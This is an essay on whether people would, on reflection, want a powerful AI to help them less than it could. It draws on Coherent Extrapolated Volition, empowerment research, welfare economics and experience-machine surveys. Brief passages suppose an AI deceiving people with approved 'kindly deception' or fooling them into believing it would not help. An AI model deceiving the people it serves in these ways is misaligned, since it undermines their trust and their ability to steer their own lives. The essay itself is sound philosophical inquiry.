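# Would people, on reflection, want a powerful AI to help them less than it could?

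## The question and the idea of idealized preferences

Extrapolated volition is what a person, or humanity as a whole, would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as the aim for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Such an AI would work out what people would want under those conditions and act wherever their extrapolated wishes agreed, rather than simply obeying orders or following a list of moral principles its programmers had written.

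Near the end of the paper, Yudkowsky discusses how accurate the AI's picture of those wishes would have to be. He guesses that people would want the AI to "satisfice", a term economists use for settling on a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. The AI would give "emergency first aid to human civilization" but would neither do humanity's work for it nor decide its future. Such an AI is a hands-off AI, one that could provide more than it does but holds back because the people it serves would want that.

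If people would, on reflection, want a powerful AI to help them less than it could, then an AI that cured every disease and settled every open problem in mathematics could wrong them by doing things they would rather have done themselves. If they would not, an AI that held back would leave them ill and ignorant for the sake of a preference they do not have. People might also want less help with some things but not others, so it is better to ask how much less help they would want, and with what, than only whether they would want less.

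### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but his helper knows the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but wouldn't help him. His volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he wants the diamond and would have asked for B if he had known where it was.

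Extrapolating Fred's volition means modeling what he would choose if he had the missing fact. With only two boxes, this step is so small that it is easy to miss. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives a similarly everyday example in which a friend asks for orange juice, the refrigerator holds only lemonade, and you bring the lemonade. The same page lists three ways to extend a person's wishes, which are more knowledge, more time to consider arguments, and better self-knowledge. More time with the arguments matters when, for example, a long talk about what revenge does to societies would persuade someone to give up a feud. Better self-knowledge might lead a man who campaigns against green shoes, and believes he does so out of public spirit, to drop the cause once he saw how much of his motive was bitterness.

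An idealized preference is one that a person would still hold after full information and careful reflection. Fred's wish for the diamond may be an idealized preference, but his wish for box A is not. The term is narrower than extrapolated volition, which also includes the kind of person Fred would like to become and, for humanity as a whole, how people would influence one another as they matured. Philosophers disagree about whether reflection yields one definite answer, and their disagreement affects any estimate of what people would want.

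Idealized preferences, as defined, need not be preferences for more help. Yudkowsky suggests that a helper could advise Fred, open the boxes, hand him box B, burn box A with a flamethrower, or slip the diamond into the box he asked for. The helper could also let Fred make the mistake so that he learns to choose future boxes more carefully. Fred would then get no diamond, but this may still be what he would want from someone who understood him.

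But Fred's mistake is useful only because it helps him choose better among later boxes. A helper who could make him a careful chooser overnight would have no reason to leave him with an empty box. The claim about earned goods goes further. A good is earned if a person has it through their own effort, skill or decisions, and bestowed if the same good, equally real, is supplied by someone or something else. The claim is that people would, on reflection, value the diamond itself more for having found it, even if the search taught them nothing they could use again.

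Extrapolated volition can include a preference for less help, because it covers whatever people care about. Yudkowsky's list of what he values in humanity includes self-reliance, alongside laughter, fairness and naughtiness. His example of help without such limits is *With Folded Hands*, Jack Williamson's 1947 story in which robots keep human beings from all harm and distress with no regard for their liberty. He uses the story to illustrate what could happen if designers solved every technical problem but gave the machine too short a list of human values.

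The procedure has no minimum output either. Yudkowsky allows that the code humanity would most want to run might not be any kind of benevolent AI, and that the system should replace itself or shut down in an orderly way if people's extrapolated wishes included not having those wishes carried out. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, describes the idea as "volitional all the way down" and treats this as a drawback, because an AI built on it would deceive people if idealized humanity approved of some kindly deception. The same feature also allows for restraint, since an AI with this aim fails by leaving its abilities unused only if people would have wanted it to use them.

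### An alien gift

One of the questions Yudkowsky prints and answers, from Samantha Atkins, is close to the worry about bestowed goods. She grants that stopping humanity from destroying itself would be wonderful. But she says the AI would still be a solution from outside, "an alien 'gift' to fix what humanity cannot", whether or not anyone called it a parent. She asks why humanity shouldn't instead improve itself, step by step, until it could deal with its own problems.

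Yudkowsky answers that the best arrangement he can imagine is for people to live under the AI's protection for a time, to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He adds that the programmers and their donors are humans who intend the repairs to happen, so humanity would, at a high level of abstraction, be solving its own problems.

The second half of this reply does little to answer Atkins's objection. If a few programmers and donors bring about the end of a disease, they may have earned something, but a nurse in Lagos who had no part in the project has still received a gift. The breathing space is a better answer, because it makes the help temporary and leaves people to do the growing up themselves. It also fits other things Yudkowsky says. He expects control to pass to direct voting once people are wise enough to vote for what they would want on reflection. He also thinks the AI would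 hurt people by arguing with them or showing them its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies and might otherwise find one day that they can answer questions only by asking the machine.

In these passages, he mainly protects humanity's part in deciding what it becomes. This does not show that a person would rather build a house than be given one. The line about not doing humanity's work covers the house too, but he offers no argument or evidence for it there.

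He also did not want readers to rely on guesses of this sort. The paper warns that speculating about what extrapolated volition would favour is great fun, useless and distracting, because the hard problem was to build an AI that would pursue any chosen aim without wiping out humanity. To discourage speculation on the mailing list discussing the idea, he set prices for it, payable as donations to his institute: $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month, $200 for a year, and $1,000 for the right to speculate until the Singularity. He was objecting to wasted effort, so the question may still have an answer. But his warning does mean that the 2004 guess deserves no special weight just because he invented the idea. The guess is a hypothesis, and evidence about how people value what they earn can count for or against it.

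### Other reasons for wanting less help

An AI might do less than it can because it respects people's preference for goods they have earned themselves. It might also do less because it could make mistakes, because people do not trust it, or because they cannot agree on what to ask for. An observer may not be able to tell which of these reasons applies.

Yudkowsky's design includes a good deal of restraint out of fear of error. He wants the AI to be slow to act on a positive wish when the extrapolation is long or uncertain, and much quicker to heed a warning. If there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow, the AI should not fill present lives with cheesecake, though it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, a young AI should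 suspend itself or call a programmer. All of this caution comes from uncertainty about what people want, so a better model of them would weaken the reason for holding back, but a preference for earning things would remain.

Distrust is harder to set aside, because it affects nearly everything people now say about AI. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with some experience of AI how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI to do. Each person judged nine tasks from a pool of 45, on a five-step scale from "None" to "The entire amount". Although participants were told to suppose that the AI could do the task completely, their answers were still strongly related to how much they trusted it. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust was associated with wanting 0.473 of a step more automation, while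 each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with wanting only 0.077 of a step less. Between the lowest and highest answers, the difference is about 1.9 steps for trust and 0.3 for fulfilment.

These figures are correlations and do not measure how much people value earning things. Worry about a dull life is only a loose stand-in for valuing having done something oneself, since a person could fear boredom and care nothing for earning, or the reverse. The figures do show that a plain "I would rather the AI did less" may have little to do with earned goods. When Wheeler and colleagues asked the people who wanted little or no automation for their reasons, the options included AI errors, the wish for human oversight, the use of personal data and the need for empathy. Enjoyment of the task was also an option, and it is the closest to the reason at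 issue here, perhaps along with the personal nature of some activities.

An AI might also hold back because people disagree, even if none of them wants less help. In an example on Arbital, people's extrapolated wishes firmly agree that they should not be eaten by a machine that turns everything into paperclips, but differ over pizza toppings. The AI should then stop the machine and leave the toppings alone. Each person might be delighted to have a pizza made and delivered, but they want different pizzas. Yudkowsky accepts that, in the extreme case, there may be nothing that humanity as a whole can be said to want. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, likewise does not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. A person's taste for earned goods does not depend on solving the problem of how to combine many people's wishes.

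Yudkowsky's 2004 guess mixes these reasons. He remarks that the AI would not need a very detailed model of people if they wanted only a limited set of emergency measures, and he expects their wishes to converge most where the need is most obvious. A designer who worries about error and disagreement therefore has reason to favor emergency aid, whatever people think about earning things for themselves.

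A cleaner test removes all three worries. Suppose an AI is competent and well-meaning, everyone knows this, and one person is choosing only for their own life. If, after reflection, that person would still want the AI to do less than it could because the good would be worth less to them as a gift, that is evidence for the claim. Wanting less help out of distrust or fear of mistakes may be sensible with real systems, but it doesn't support the claim.

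### A scale of help

To make "less help" more specific, the scale below sets five fixed points. It uses two goods as examples because the same setting can matter a great deal for one good and hardly at all for another.

| Level | What the AI does | Disease | Playing the piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | People rely on their own medicine | People learn as they do now |
| Emergency floor | Prevents the worst harms and leaves the rest to people | Stops a plague that would kill millions | Nothing |
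| Better general conditions | Improves everyone's circumstances without delivering particular achievements | Makes bodies hardier and air cleaner | Gives people more free time and hands that do not stiffen with age |
| Help on request | Does what a person asks | Cures anyone who asks | Teaches, or supplies the skill outright, as the person prefers |
| Full provision | Supplies every good it can without waiting for a request | Ends illness | Gives everyone the skill |

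Yudkowsky's guess fits the emergency floor. His separate suggestion of a few stable background rules for everyone is closer to better general conditions. Some scenarios in the literature go further than full provision. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarizes twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, including a benevolent dictatorship in which an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. This scenario adds government to provision, but an AI could supply every good without ruling anyone, and a person might welcome the goods while objecting to being ruled.

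Help on request fits the order only roughly, because it can range from no help to nearly full provision depending on what a person asks for. People may also ask for more or less help now than they would want on reflection.

The best level of help may differ from one good to another. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, 16.0 per cent of answers were "None" and 15.0 per cent were "The entire amount", with the rest spread between. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average was 2.40 for travel tasks and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. These answers reflect the distrust described above, and they concern shares of single tasks, not policies for a civilization. Even so, they make it doubtful that people would choose the same level of help for everything.

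To estimate how far down this scale people would want a trusted AI to stay, we first need to define what counts as earned when a powerful helper is available. The evidence includes the experience machine (a thought experiment about a life of simulated success), arguments about whether effort gives goods their value, studies of autonomy, and the prices people pay to do or decide things themselves. All of it shows what people think and do now, so we need to correct for what reflection would change. We can then estimate the result numerically for each good and choose a form of help to match.

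## What counts as earned when a powerful helper is present

Someone who builds a boat alone supplies all the effort, skill and decisions, and there is no need to ask which of these makes the boat earned. A powerful helper can take over one of them and leave the rest to the builder, so anyone who claims that people value earned goods has to specify which part of earning people value.

### Five parts of earning

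The parts are effort, skill, control over the outcome, need for the effort, and credit. Each can occur without the others.

Suppose a tractor is pulling a bus out of the mud and a passenger pushes from behind until his arms ache. He makes an effort, but pushing takes no skill, the bus would have come out without him, and he deserves no particular thanks. A Portuguese speaker reading a menu in Lisbon uses a skill without trying, and if every dish has a photograph beside it, she would have known what to order anyway. Someone who turns up a thermostat has complete control over the room's temperature, but turning a dial takes no effort or skill, and the credit for the heat belongs to the people who built the boiler.

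Need differs from the others because it can exist when nobody does anything. Suppose a man is in bed with a broken leg while weeds cover his vegetable plot, and no one else will clear it. The plot needs hard work, but he does none and has no control over what happens to it. Deserved credit usually requires some effort or skill, though philosophers dispute whether it also requires control. People may congratulate a new sales manager on a record quarter that ended before she arrived, but she has done nothing to deserve it.

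A capable AI first threatens the need to work. If it could supply a good as soon as someone asked, nobody would have to work for that good, even if people still did all the work themselves. Similarly, a man who lives next door to a bakery doesn't need to bake his own bread, but if he does, he still makes the effort, uses his skill, controls the work and gets the credit. Plenty of people bake even though they don't need to. But if people value the need itself, they lose something just by having such an AI available.

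### A million dollars, given two ways

In his 2009 essay *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that wants you to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will make $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250. Another AI gives you $1,000,000 and leaves you to earn your $999,750 as well, so you end up with $1,999,750. One of the voices in the essay concludes that this second AI "helped you more, but it constrained your destiny less".

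This sounds perverse, but a short formula shows why it could be true. Let *e* be what you earn and *h(e)* the help you get if you earn that much. You end up with

*y(e) = e + h(e)*

If you earn less than the target, the top-up AI gives you 1,000,000 − *e*, where *e* is what you earn. Your total, *y*, is then *e* + (1,000,000 − *e*), which is always 1,000,000. If you earn more than the target, it gives you nothing. The lump-sum AI gives you 1,000,000 whatever you earn, so *y* is 1,000,000 + *e*.

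| You earn | Top-up AI gives | You end with | Lump-sum AI gives | You end with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,200,000 |

Dependence on one's own choices is how much the outcome would change if the person acted differently, given how the helper would respond. In this example, it is the change in *y* per extra dollar earned, which equals 1 plus the change in *h*. Below the target, the top-up AI reduces its help by a dollar for each extra dollar the person earns, so dependence is 1 − 1 = 0. The lump-sum AI gives the same help whatever the person earns, so dependence is 1, as it would be with no helper.

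The size of *h* does not appear in that calculation, so adding any fixed sum to the help does not change how much your earnings matter. The amount of help is therefore separate from the loss of control, and someone who objects to losing control need not object to a large gift.

Economists have studied the many policies in between as welfare systems. Moffitt (2003), in *The Negative Income Tax and the Evolution of U.S. Welfare Policy*, gives the benefit as *B = G − tY*, where *G* is a guaranteed income, *Y* is what the family earns and *t* is the rate at which the benefit shrinks as earnings rise. Dependence is then 1 − *t*. Most American welfare programs once had a rate of 100 per cent, so they worked like a top-up AI. Milton Friedman, who proposed a negative income tax in 1962, later suggested a guarantee of $3,600 a year for a family of four and a rate of 50 per cent. A family that earned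 $4,000 would end up with $5,600, which is $2,000 more than if it earned nothing. Dependence can also be negative, because some programs have "notches", income limits at which the whole benefit stops, so an extra hour of work can leave a family poorer.

The money example makes the lump sum look better than it should in two ways. First, a dollar matters less to a rich person. With no help, going from $500,000 to $1,000,000 doubles what you have, but after the lump sum the same work takes you from $1,500,000 to $2,000,000, an increase of a third. You still earn $500,000, but it may matter less to you. Second, many goods do not come in amounts, so giving them at all removes the chance to earn them. If an AI cures your illness, you cannot earn a second cure, and once it has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it.

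Computer scientists have a measure of control that does not depend on money. They call it empowerment, and it is roughly how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. *AvE* (2020), a paper on assistive AI, describes it as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states a person can reach. Suppose you can choose to earn nothing, $250,000, $500,000 or $750,000. Under the lump-sum AI, these choices lead to four different totals, so you have two bits of empowerment. Under the top-up AI, they all lead to the same total, so you have zero bits. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a bystander who loses empowerment in the same way. The bystander's actions lead to different futures until an assistant starts helping someone else, and then they all lead to the same future.

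An assistant trained to increase a person's empowerment behaves differently from one trained to deliver results. In *AvE*, the assistant clears a path rather than carrying the person to the goal, and people who reach their goals take longer to get there. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing software. Its assistant fills in the predictable code and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. But empowerment measures only how much control a person has. A machine that granted any wish at the press of a button would score very highly, even though its owner would have done almost nothing to earn the results.

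### Whether the outcome still depends on you

Yudkowsky presents the $250 case as an argument between two views, here called the fixed-gift view and the policy view. On the fixed-gift view, you made 99.975 per cent of the money. The AI has handed over its $250 and left, so if you stop working now, you will have only $250. On the policy view, your attempt to steer your future was an illusion, because you were always going to end up with a million. If you had been going to slack off, the AI would have foreseen it and given you $1,000,000.

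The fixed-gift and policy views differ in what they hold constant. Strictly, the AI responds to its prediction of your earnings, *p*, so if you earn *e*, you end up with *y = e + h(p)*. The fixed-gift view leaves *p* at $999,750 and changes only *e*, so each extra dollar you earn adds a dollar to *y*. The policy view changes *p* along with *e*, as an accurate prediction would have changed, so *y* stays the same.

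The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very accurate predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. The money is already there or not, so taking both boxes always gets you an extra $1,000. But people who take only the closed box nearly always find the million in it. Yudkowsky's policy voice takes one box, and it reasons about the $250 the same way.

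Most cases of AI help don't require a solution to Newcomb's Problem. The two views differ only because the AI gives its money early and then leaves. If it stayed, checked balances every December and made up the difference for anyone who slacked off, the total would not depend on work on either view. A powerful AI that looks after people for years is much more like the AI that stays than the one that gives $250 and leaves.

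The fixed-gift voice also complains that the policy view makes a gift good or bad according to the AI's exact reasoning. A commenter on the essay suggested a simpler test: ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less. A further comment proposed checking whether the difference in outcomes would have been proportional to the difference in your actions. This is what dependence means here, and it resolves most of the puzzle. It also handles Yudkowsky's most awkward variation, in which an AI gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. This AI writes the same check as the lump-sum AI, but if you had earned only $500,000, it would have given you $1,499,750. To tell how much control a helper has left you, you need to know what it would have given you if you had acted differently, as well as what it gave you.

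Some commenters sided with the fixed-gift view. One argued that you can find out how much the AI helped by asking how much you would have made without it. That gives $250, which is the right amount of help, but it doesn't measure how much control you have. Another said that the future still depends heavily on you, since you earn riches if you work and live in idleness on a fortune you were given if you don't. This is a better objection. The top-up AI fixes your total, but how you live still depends on you, and if you care about having earned the money, you can still earn nearly all of it. But you can't affect whether you end up a millionaire.

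So the top-up AI leaves you effort, skill and most of the credit while taking away control and need. Philosophers have long asked whether someone can deserve credit without having control. In an example by Harry Frankfurt, Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, unaware that Black would have made him do it if he had not. Black never has to act, and Jones seems fully to blame although the killing would have happened anyway. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) accepts Frankfurt's conclusion that responsibility does not require control. The same should hold for praise. If a student writes a fine essay while a tutor waits to rewrite any bad one, the student deserves the credit, even though a fine essay was certain. The top-up AI is in the tutor's position if it predicts that you will earn exactly $1,000,000. It then gives you nothing, and you still could not have ended up with less.

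*Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* argues that a helper who stands ready to enable a person to do something they otherwise couldn't can be relevant to what that person is capable of, even if the helper never acts. If so, a silent intervener may also matter to whether Jones has the capacities that responsibility requires. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave a case that suggests something similar. Someone secretly rigs a machine to shoot a voter if they vote the wrong way. The voter happens to vote the right way, so the machine never fires, but rigging it was still a serious wrong. The case shows that people can object to what someone would have done, but it does not show that the waiting tutor wrongs the student, because a threat of death is much worse than a promise of money.

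If people mainly want credit for their work, designers can let the AI make up every shortfall after people have done their own work, but if people want control, the AI has to let some shortfalls stand.

### Two dangers of strong help

Yudkowsky warns that help could be so strong that people's choices no longer affect whether they get the outcome they want. He also warns that people could believe help is so reliable that they stop using their own strength.

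Human helpers seldom completely cut the link between what a person does and how well her life goes, because they cannot predict or arrange enough. A parent can pay a daughter's rent, but cannot adjust each exam, friendship and job so that her life turns out equally well whatever she does. An AI that could predict her closely might leave her choices with no effect on how well her life goes, whether or not she knew.

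Whether people keep trying depends on what they believe about the help they get. Yudkowsky's example is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who still has things to do but not much reason to do them. He adds that only some overhelped children turn out this way. The fund is a lump sum, so every dollar the child earns adds to the total. With a secret top-up, the person works as hard as ever, but the work makes no difference to the total. The lump-sum AI therefore protects people's control better than the top-up AI, but it may still discourage effort. One commenter expected to lose all motivation to work if they learned that the rules had been made easier than those of independent life.

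Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence might be able to fool people into believing it would not help, and then help anyway. He rejects this because people can want to actually steer their lives, not merely believe that they do. He is also wary of altering people so that they keep trying, and would rather change their surroundings first, for instance by giving them a world with better, stable rules. His concern is with how a person's own life goes; he says he would care only that curing cancer got done.

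Welfare systems offer some evidence on how the link between effort and reward affects how much people work. Friedman, as Mises Daily quotes him, conceded that a negative income tax reduces people's incentive to help themselves, but said that topping up incomes to a fixed minimum would remove it entirely. Moffitt shows why restoring the link may not make people work more. When benefits are withdrawn more slowly as earnings rise, some people who did not work start to, but others who earned too much to qualify now get a benefit and cut their hours. In simulations for single mothers with a guarantee of half the poverty line, lowering the withdrawal rate from 100 to 75 per cent reduced the weekly hours lost from 0.81 to 0.49 if people respond weakly to incentives, but raised them from 2.06 to 2.22 if they respond strongly. In a 1970s experiment in Seattle and Denver, a lower rate led husbands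 and wives to work less, though it usually led single mothers to work more.

In Finland, a lottery moved 2,000 unemployed people from minimum unemployment benefits to a basic income of the same size, which strengthened the link between their work and their income. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2022), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, found that the share of full-time pay these people would lose to taxes and withdrawn benefits fell by 23 percentage points, but the number of days they worked in the first year did not change detectably. People may fail to find jobs however much they want them, so this is weak evidence of how much they valued control. But it suggests that an AI could give people back a good deal of control without making them try harder.

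The closest evidence on help from an AI comes from experiments on what happens after the help stops. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, one group did twelve fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, then lost it without warning for three more. They solved 57 per cent of those three and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. The comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the assistant could help weak participants avoid exclusion.

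A second trial fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in correct answers was smaller, with 71 per cent for people who had used the AI and 77 per cent for those who had worked alone. The AI users also skipped more, 10 per cent against 7, but that difference was too small to rule out chance. Most of the harm appeared among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. Those who used it for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who worked alone. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain this. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, the AI users again gave fewer correct answers and skipped more.

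These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the tests came immediately afterwards, and nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right. The trials also measured what people do after help ends, whereas Yudkowsky worries about people who expect it to continue. Still, the trials make it plausible that easy answers weaken the habit of trying. Anyone who might have to manage without the AI has a practical reason to want less of that kind of help. If the AI will always be available, that reason mostly disappears, and losing the ability matters only to people who wanted it for its own sake.

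## What the experience machine shows about earning

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that stimulates the brain so that a person floating in a tank thinks and feels they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Customers pick two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out for a few minutes or hours to pick the next two years. While inside, they believe it is all really happening. Nozick asked whether anyone should plug in for life, and expected readers to refuse.

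Philosophers mostly use the experience machine to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain affect how well a person's life goes. It also seems to support the claim about earned goods, because someone in the tank has the experience of writing a novel but hasn't written one. A person who refuses to enter may want to write the novel themselves. But they may only want a real novel to exist, whoever writes it, and a capable AI could give them that.

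### Three machines

Nozick offers three reasons for refusing to plug into the machine. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave, kind or witty. They also want contact with something deeper than a world that human beings have made.

The wish to do things is the closest of Nozick's reasons to a wish to earn them. He asks in parentheses why people want to do the activities rather than merely experience them, but he doesn't answer. Doing is also broader than earning. A woman who dances in her kitchen earns nothing by it, yet in the tank she would lose the actual dancing. She doesn't lose it if an AI can dance better than she can.

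Nozick then adds more machines to supply what the first one lacks. One of them, the transformation machine, turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, as long as they remain themselves. He is sure that nobody would use it to improve their character and then plug into the experience machine. He doesn't say that people would refuse the better character itself, even though courage from a machine is clearly a bestowed good.

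The result machine "produces in the world any result you would produce", and it adds your contribution to anything you would have done with others. Suppose Ines would write a good novel if she gave it five years. The result machine puts that novel in the shops, and the only thing missing is her five years of writing. The book and its readers are real, and the book would be worse if Ines had less talent.

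This is much closer to a helpful AI than the experience machine is. The experience machine could make a doctor feel that she had cured malaria while people went on dying of it, whereas an AI might cure it. If she refused to live in the machine, we would still know little about whether she would mind an AI curing malaria before she did.

The result machine still differs from an AI in two ways. It produces only what its user would have produced, so Ines gets a novel no better than her own, while an AI might write a better one. And because Nozick adds it to the earlier machines, its user presumably lies in the tank, believing she is at her desk. An AI could give Ines the book openly and leave her with five free years, so she might be delighted with the book even if she would hate the tank.

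Nozick declines to discuss the result machine in detail, so he gives no argument that people would refuse it. He does say that the most disturbing thing about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us", and he suggests that perhaps we want to live our own lives, in contact with reality. The table below separates the two wishes in that suggestion.

| | The person really decides and acts | Something else supplies the result |
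|---|---|---|
| **The result is real** | Ordinary life | The result machine, or an AI that provides goods |
| **The result is simulated** | A machine in which people still make their own decisions | The experience machine |

The claim about earned goods compares ordinary life with a life in which something else supplies real goods. Nozick's question compares ordinary life with the experience machine, which changes both whether the goods are real and whether the person earns them. The philosophers Felipe De Brigard, Dan Weijers and Richard Rowland have all surveyed people about machines that supply experiences, but none of these surveys offered the result machine.

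Nozick's 1989 discussion of the machine came a little closer to the idea of earning. He wrote that people want particular kinds of contact with reality, including changing it and creating new things themselves. He also wrote that they want their choices to be real, and he thought a person on the machine would make none. An AI that builds someone a house takes away one chance to create something, but that person can still choose freely and change a great deal else.

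Nozick's 1989 discussion also includes a case without a machine. Few parents, he says, would want their child to have a happy life based on deception, in which critics and friends only pretended to admire the child's art. The child wants real admiration, not just the belief that people admire him. Yudkowsky rejects secret help for much the same reason, but neither argument shows how many people want to earn their success.

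Nozick also argues that most people would give up some happiness for a life that improves over time instead of declining. An AI that provided everything on the first day would leave little room for improvement. But it could provide a little more each year, so wanting a life that improves gives people a reason to have the gifts spread out but no reason to earn them.

### What people choose

In August 2012, Weijers surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's version, about 84 per cent, preferred reality to the machine. The philosophy and marketing students' answers did not differ significantly.

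The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives a figure of 71 per cent for a shorter version by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven. Hindriks and Douven also asked about an experience pill and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. The functioning pill is more like the transformation machine, because it gives a real benefit to someone who goes on living in the world. But someone who takes it may still care a good deal about earning, since they might want a better memory so they can achieve more with it.

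Most people refuse the machine when asked in roughly Nozick's way. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) argues that the best explanation is status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things to stay as they are. Psychologists have found this bias in much smaller choices. When researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, only about 10 per cent accepted an offer to swap. In a study of electricity customers, about 60 per cent preferred whichever mix of price and reliability the researchers had labelled as their current one, and 6 per cent preferred the mix that another group had.

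To test for the bias, Weijers reverses Nozick's story. You are at a conference on the experience machine when someone tells you that you are already in one. You take a pill that brings you out, and find that reality is slightly duller. Nearly all your friends and family are in machines themselves or never existed, and your real father is not the man you know as Dad. Another pill would send you back with no memory of having left. Weijers says that far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's.

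De Brigard had already tried something similar on groups of 24 students. He told them they were living in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When he said their real life was in a maximum security prison, only 3 of 24 chose to leave. When he said they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did. In a third version, he said only that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay.

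The prison result shows little about bias, since anyone might want to avoid prison. The Monaco result is more surprising, but an even split among 24 people is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 31 to 69 per cent. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, also points out that these stories make the machine the status quo, so status quo bias remains but now favors staying in the machine.

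Another reason to stay in the machine is that leaving means losing everyone you know. The philosopher Basil Smith criticized De Brigard's experiments for treating relationships differently from Nozick's story, and for their small samples and thinly described procedure. Smith surveyed a broader group in two countries and found that 71 per cent would stay in the machine if leaving meant starting life again. Weijers accepts that losing relationships may make the status quo bias look larger than it is, but he thinks some of it would remain.

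*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) later tested whether relationships affect people's choice, using American adults recruited online. Participants read about a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences and freedom from illness, but no contact with real people. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said that accepting a permanent place would be best for them. Another 101 people read the same description but were also told that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of them accepted. Many people who refuse the machine therefore seem to do so because they don't want to leave other people. That reason doesn't apply to a house or a cure from an AI, which they could enjoy with their families.

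Smith also made the more basic objection that nobody answering a questionnaire can take on the state of mind of someone who really faces so large a decision. Weijers rejects this. The objection does make any single percentage hard to trust, but it weakens comparisons between two equally hard-to-imagine wordings less, so the rise from 42 to 68 per cent is more informative than either figure alone.

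Distrust affects these answers, as it did in Wheeler and colleagues' survey. Weijers notes that everyone has seen computers crash, so the machine may feel risky even when people are told it works perfectly.

### A choice for Boris

To reduce these distortions, Weijers wrote a scenario about a stranger. Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must choose reality or the machine for good, and he won't remember choosing. Respondents say which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

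Rowland reports that 54.5 per cent chose the machine. Rowland gives the sample as 82 people, but Weijers mentions 77, which is probably right, because 42 out of 77 is 54.5 per cent and no whole number out of 82 gives that percentage.

In his 2018 summary, Weijers puts the difference between this scenario and Nozick's at 40 percentage points. He attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to neutralizing the status quo. The stranger figure is harder to interpret than the other two, because people may judge more calmly when their own life is not at stake, or they may care less whether a stranger's life is real.

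In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr reports evidence that philosophers' training does not protect them from such effects. If that is right, the near-consensus among philosophers that the machine refutes hedonism is not much better evidence than the students' answers.

All of this is compatible with people valuing reality. In Weijers's scenario, the machine offers Boris a far more enjoyable life, so someone could value reality and still advise him to give it up. Rowland argues that many people think reality is good for a person in itself but that a large enough gain in pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this view, because far more people chose to stay in the machine when their real life would be wretched than when it would be pleasant.

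Rowland tested the idea by rewriting the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. His best experiences had been split evenly between the machine and reality, and he would not go on living unless he actively chose one. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said he should choose the real life. Of the eight who picked the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The survey had no option saying that the choice made no difference, which hedonists might have preferred, but only one of the 73 indicated that they would have chosen it.

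When two lives are equally happy, a tiny preference for reality is enough to decide between them. Rowland's survey therefore suggests that nearly everyone values reality somewhat, but it can't measure how much. Weijers's results suggest that this value has limits, since about half of his students thought a much more enjoyable life was worth more than reality.

The same reasoning puts a rough upper limit on how many people care about making real decisions. Rowland told people that someone in the machine would only feel as if they were making decisions and striving for goals. Anyone who valued really doing these things, even slightly, had a reason to choose the real life, but so did anyone who cared only about reality. So probably no more than about 90 per cent of this group valued real decisions for their own sake, and the share could be much lower. Most of them explained their choice by saying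 that reality matters in itself, which is not quite the same as saying that Boris should do things for himself.

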